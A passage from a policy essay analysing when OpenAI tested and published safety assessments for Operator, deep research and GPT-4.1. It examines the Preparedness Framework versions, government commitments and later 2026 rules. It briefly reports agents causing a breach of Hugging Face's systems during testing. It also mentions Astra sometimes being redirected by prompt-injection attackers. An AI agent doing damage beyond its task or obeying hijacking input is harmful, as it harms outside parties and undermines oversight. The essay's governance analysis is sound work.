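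Leaving injection out of the 2025 ratings was therefore reasonable, but injection should still influence decisions under the framework. Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards make severe harm sufficiently unlikely. That judgement should include the model's resistance to hijacking, even if this never becomes a category of its own. Resistance matters more for a model like Astra, whose hacking ability is rated Critical and which Gray Swan's attackers could still sometimes redirect, than it did for an agent that struggled to format text in a web page.

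## When a product built on an existing model needs its own published assessment

OpenAI adapted both agents from existing models, but only one of those models was public. GPT-4o had been in use for months when OpenAI adapted it for Operator, and anyone could read its system card. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had neither released nor described in a system card. Paying users could not see that model's test results for the first 23 days after deep research launched.

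When deep research launched on 2 February 2025, the closest published assessment was OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, released two days earlier. OpenAI rated that smaller model Medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. The deep research card of 25 February was therefore the first detailed public risk assessment of a full-size o3 model. OpenAI released the finished o3 on 16 April and described its card as the first under version 2 of the framework. By then, subscribers had been using an early version of the model in deep research for 73 days.

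A developer that builds a product on an existing model has to decide whether to test the product, whether to publish the results, and when to publish them. OpenAI tested both Operator and deep research before launch, so the dispute over deep research was about publication.

### Three weeks without a system card

When OpenAI launched deep research, it promised "even more rigorous testing" over the following weeks and months. It expected to extend access to Plus subscribers in about a month if the product continued to pass its safety checks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in late 2024, found this "very vague". Mowshowitz quoted his objections in *We're in Deep Research*, a post from February 2025. Brundage supported staged releases, but not on the basis that "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". He asked whether OpenAI had so far run only automated tests, without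 red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and whether it would stop the release if later tests indicated a High rating.

OpenAI told Mowshowitz in a formal statement that it had put the early o3 through safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and internal reviews, which identified the model as Medium risk. It said it had also tested the added risks of browsing and would publish a system card when it opened the product to Plus users. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI believed that it had to test a model before even a limited release, but that its duty to publish began only with a release to Plus users, free users or API developers.

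OpenAI's position is strongest on the order of testing, launch and publication. Testing before launch can stop a dangerous release, but even a card published on launch day comes too late for outsiders to object beforehand. Delaying the card also allowed more testing. OpenAI wrote in it that early work had revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks".

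That extra work makes it harder to tell what OpenAI knew on 2 February. The card's sections on outside red teaming, prompt injection, disallowed content and privacy give no dates for the testing, so OpenAI answered Brundage's question about the state of testing at launch only in general terms.

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the line between Pro subscribers and everyone else. Anyone could pay the $200, perhaps using a VPN to appear to be in another country, and could open several accounts to get more than 100 queries a month. He thought there was a better case for distinguishing between a chatbot and an API. His objection to the price is persuasive, because a high price deters casual users but not people with bad intentions.

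He conceded that such a slow and limited product was probably harmless. He worried more about how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure and with higher stakes if it already released a model this way. He had the impression that OpenAI had rushed the launch to draw attention away from R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but stressed that nobody had confirmed this.

The delay also kept two findings from the public. On 3 February, OpenAI disclosed only that deep research was Medium risk, which was also o3-mini's overall rating. Anyone who assumed the two models had the same four ratings would have missed the rise in cybersecurity from Low to Medium. The public also couldn't read OpenAI's warning about novices and biological threats, which Willison called "slightly unsettling" on the day the card appeared. Neither finding would have blocked the launch, because the framework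 allowed OpenAI to deploy Medium models. But without the delay, outside specialists could have started checking the evidence three weeks earlier.

Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI should use deep research in all future Preparedness testing. OpenAI had apparently assessed o3-mini without giving its testers deep research, though it released the two products within days of each other. A person planning an attack can use one product to find information and another to work with it, so a new product can make an older model's assessment out of date even if that model hasn't changed.

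### What OpenAI had promised governments

Mowshowitz considered the delay "strongly against the spirit" of commitments that OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. He described both as promises to publish safety information for "all new significant model public releases". Of the two, only the White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains that phrase.

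In that document, companies promised reports covering their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The promise applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, but it is unclear whether the threshold rises as companies release better models. Deep research probably met it in either case, since even without browsing it did far better than o1 on the harder hacking challenges. It also seems clearly to count as a public release, since anyone can buy a subscription to it.

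OpenAI therefore very likely had to publish a report, and it did. The commitment sets no deadline, so the 23-day gap did not violate its wording.

The document's introduction gives Mowshowitz's reading more support. It says that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, and that this duty includes publishing the results of risk assessments. This suggests that the results should come out before the product, or at least with it. But the introduction sets out principles, and none of the eight numbered commitments repeats the point about timing.

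The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is looser about publication. OpenAI and 15 other organisations agreed to assess risks before deployment, taking account of the context in which people would use a system. They also agreed to report capabilities and limitations publicly, and to be open about how they carried out the commitments unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. OpenAI's testing before launch was consistent with these commitments, which don't specify when a company should publish the results of a particular assessment.

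OpenAI had a better record on such promises than its competitors. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was 52%. That score doesn't show whether 23 days was too long, but it suggests that OpenAI was one of the more open companies.

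Operator shows a different gap in the White House commitments. Companies agreed to pay significant attention to the effects of tool use when red teaming new models, and a browser brings this kind of risk. However, the commitments cover only models more powerful than the frontier. CUA was very good at using websites but was not more powerful overall than o1. OpenAI published a system card for Operator, but the commitments did not require a report on it. A company could give an older model a risky new tool, and none of the promises about particular models would apply.

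### When OpenAI had to test and when it had to publish

Under the beta framework, OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, often enough to notice "any non-trivial capability change". It would test them whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled, or when there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Reinforcement learning on browsing tasks could clearly produce a non-trivial change, so both agents needed testing under this rule.

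The beta framework did not explicitly require OpenAI to publish the results. The Preparedness team sent monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board, and employees could see decisions, with some redactions. OpenAI therefore did not break its own framework by launching deep research without a system card. The case against the delay in publishing one depends on the company's commitments to governments and on what the public could reasonably expect.

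In version 2, OpenAI replaced the beta's rule with one about deployments. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how OpenAI will keep those risks low enough. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments the rule covers:

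- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system, including significant agents used only inside OpenAI, that substantially raises the capability frontier
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

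According to a footnote, models fine-tuned from a model that OpenAI has found to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

The new rule suits agents better because it explicitly covers features as well as models, but it removed the beta's only numerical trigger, the doubling of effective compute. The change log in version 2 omits both changes, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the log is incomplete.

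In Version 2, OpenAI also promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked category and the reasoning behind its decision, though it may redact or summarize some of this. The policy doesn't define a major deployment or set a publication date. If OpenAI decided that a Pro-only launch was not major, it could repeat the deep research schedule without breaking the new policy.

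### Version 2 applied to both products

Version 2 did not exist when the agents came out, but they make a useful test of its wording.

| Wording in version 2 | Operator, January 2025 | Deep research, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for outside release | Probably not, because its base was GPT-4o and OpenAI had already released o1 | Yes, and OpenAI gives o3 as an example |
| Agent that substantially raises the capability frontier | Arguable | Probably, given its hacking and research scores |
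| New feature that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Probably, because OpenAI's published GPT-4o tests had not covered a visual browser | No published report on the full o3 existed |
| Fine-tuned from a model already found to be below High | Yes | No published finding to rely on |

The framework clearly applied to deep research. OpenAI believed that its models were on the cusp of High in biology, so the product had a plausible chance of reaching that threshold, and there was no earlier Safeguards Report that could have covered the risk. The framework would have applied even if deep research had not been an agent.

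The answer for Operator depends much more on interpretation. CUA far outscored earlier models on OSWorld, which looks like a substantial increase in the capability frontier, but it barely beat the best specialized agent on WebArena. And if the frontier means the most that any model can do in biology, hacking or AI research, a model that is good at using websites may not raise it. This reading fits the framework's purpose best, but the wording does not require it.

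The example about new features more clearly suggests that Operator needed its own assessment, because its browser let it attempt sign-ups and orders, and GPT-4o's published assessment no longer covered everything the product could do. The footnote on fine-tuning suggests the opposite, because CUA came from a model that OpenAI had rated well below High in the relevant categories. The two provisions are compatible if OpenAI tests only what the new feature might add and needs no new safeguards when it finds nothing. OpenAI did roughly this with its replication and biology scenarios.

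The rule is somewhat circular, because OpenAI must estimate a product's capability to decide whether it needs a full test of that capability. Forecasts and quick checks can provide the estimate without a full test, but they work best when the base model is far from a threshold. When o3 Operator inherited its ratings four months later, its base model was only just below High in biology, so even a small error in the estimate could have led to the wrong rating.

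Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" also excludes planned gains from the fourth example, even if they are just as large. The general rule would still cover a planned update if it had a plausible chance of reaching High. Leaving the word out would be simpler, since a model is equally dangerous whether or not its developers expected the improvement.

Outsiders have little chance to correct these judgements. If the Safety Advisory Group decides that a product falls outside the framework, OpenAI may publish no results, and the public may not learn that the group considered the matter. A short public explanation would help, even when a full card is unnecessary. OpenAI's addendum on o3 Operator came close to this by giving reasons for relying on the o3 ratings, so readers could see where the reasoning was weak.

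Assessing each component separately would also have missed a change in the biology level. When OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent, it treated the result as High in biology, a level it had assigned to neither original product.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing report

In April 2025, the month it adopted version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, first to developers, without a safety report. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had published such reports for its earlier fine-tuned models. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* mentions criticism of the release and reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software.

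A gain of that size is significant, but it does not show that GPT-4.1 needed a new assessment under version 2. The same month, OpenAI found that o3, its strongest reasoning model, was below High in every tracked category, so it had good reason to think GPT-4.1 was too. The White House commitment also would not have required a report if GPT-4.1 was no more powerful overall than the models already on the market.

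The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position in February. As Mowshowitz described it, OpenAI thought it had to publish a card when it made a new model available through the API. Taken literally, that would have included GPT-4.1. OpenAI could answer that it meant only frontier models, but this would leave many widely used models without cards.

Those models can still have safety problems that a catastrophic-risk framework does not track. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. Red-teaming companies have a commercial interest in finding problems, and a threefold increase can be small in absolute terms if the original rate was low. If OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.1, developers could have compared SplxAI's result with OpenAI's own. This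 is a good reason to publish ordinary safety test results for every widely used model, even if a full set of Preparedness evaluations would add little.

### Company and legal rules in 2026

Cybersecurity concerns, rather than disputes over product launches, have since given OpenAI reason to revise its framework again. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the policy after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the same evidence about Astra, along with the breach of Hugging Face's systems during a model test. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

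The breach showed a limit of any rule based on product launches. The agents did the damage during testing, so a card published at release would have come too late to warn anyone. Version 2 already addressed part of this problem by covering significant agents used only inside the company and by allowing OpenAI to assess a model partway through development. But the commitment to publish still applies only to major deployments.

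OpenAI set out more specific rules for updating assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document also covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

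OpenAI writes a model report on the risks and safeguards of each model in scope. If the model is subject to the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. When it releases an updated model, OpenAI may also run what it calls light-touch evaluations to find out whether the model needs a new report or more safeguards, which is a practical answer to the circularity in version 2.

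OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exception for an upcoming release avoids duplicated work, but people will keep using the older model while its report is out of date. If the new release is delayed, the report will stay out of date for longer than planned.

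OpenAI now says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". This is a firmer promise than its earlier one for deep research, which tied publication to wider access. It still leaves some room for dispute, because OpenAI could call a limited release a preview rather than a launch.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives developers less discretion. As enacted in 2025, the law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so it could miss a capable model trained with less.

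If the California rule had been in force in February 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to publish a report on deep research by launch day, provided the early o3 was above the compute threshold. OpenAI could hardly have argued that selling access to subscribers wasn't deployment. Operator would have been a closer case, because regulators and the company could reasonably have disagreed about whether giving GPT-4o substantial new training and a browser made CUA a substantially modified model. Under the European update rule, they could have disagreed similarly about whether the browser materially increased GPT-4o's risk.
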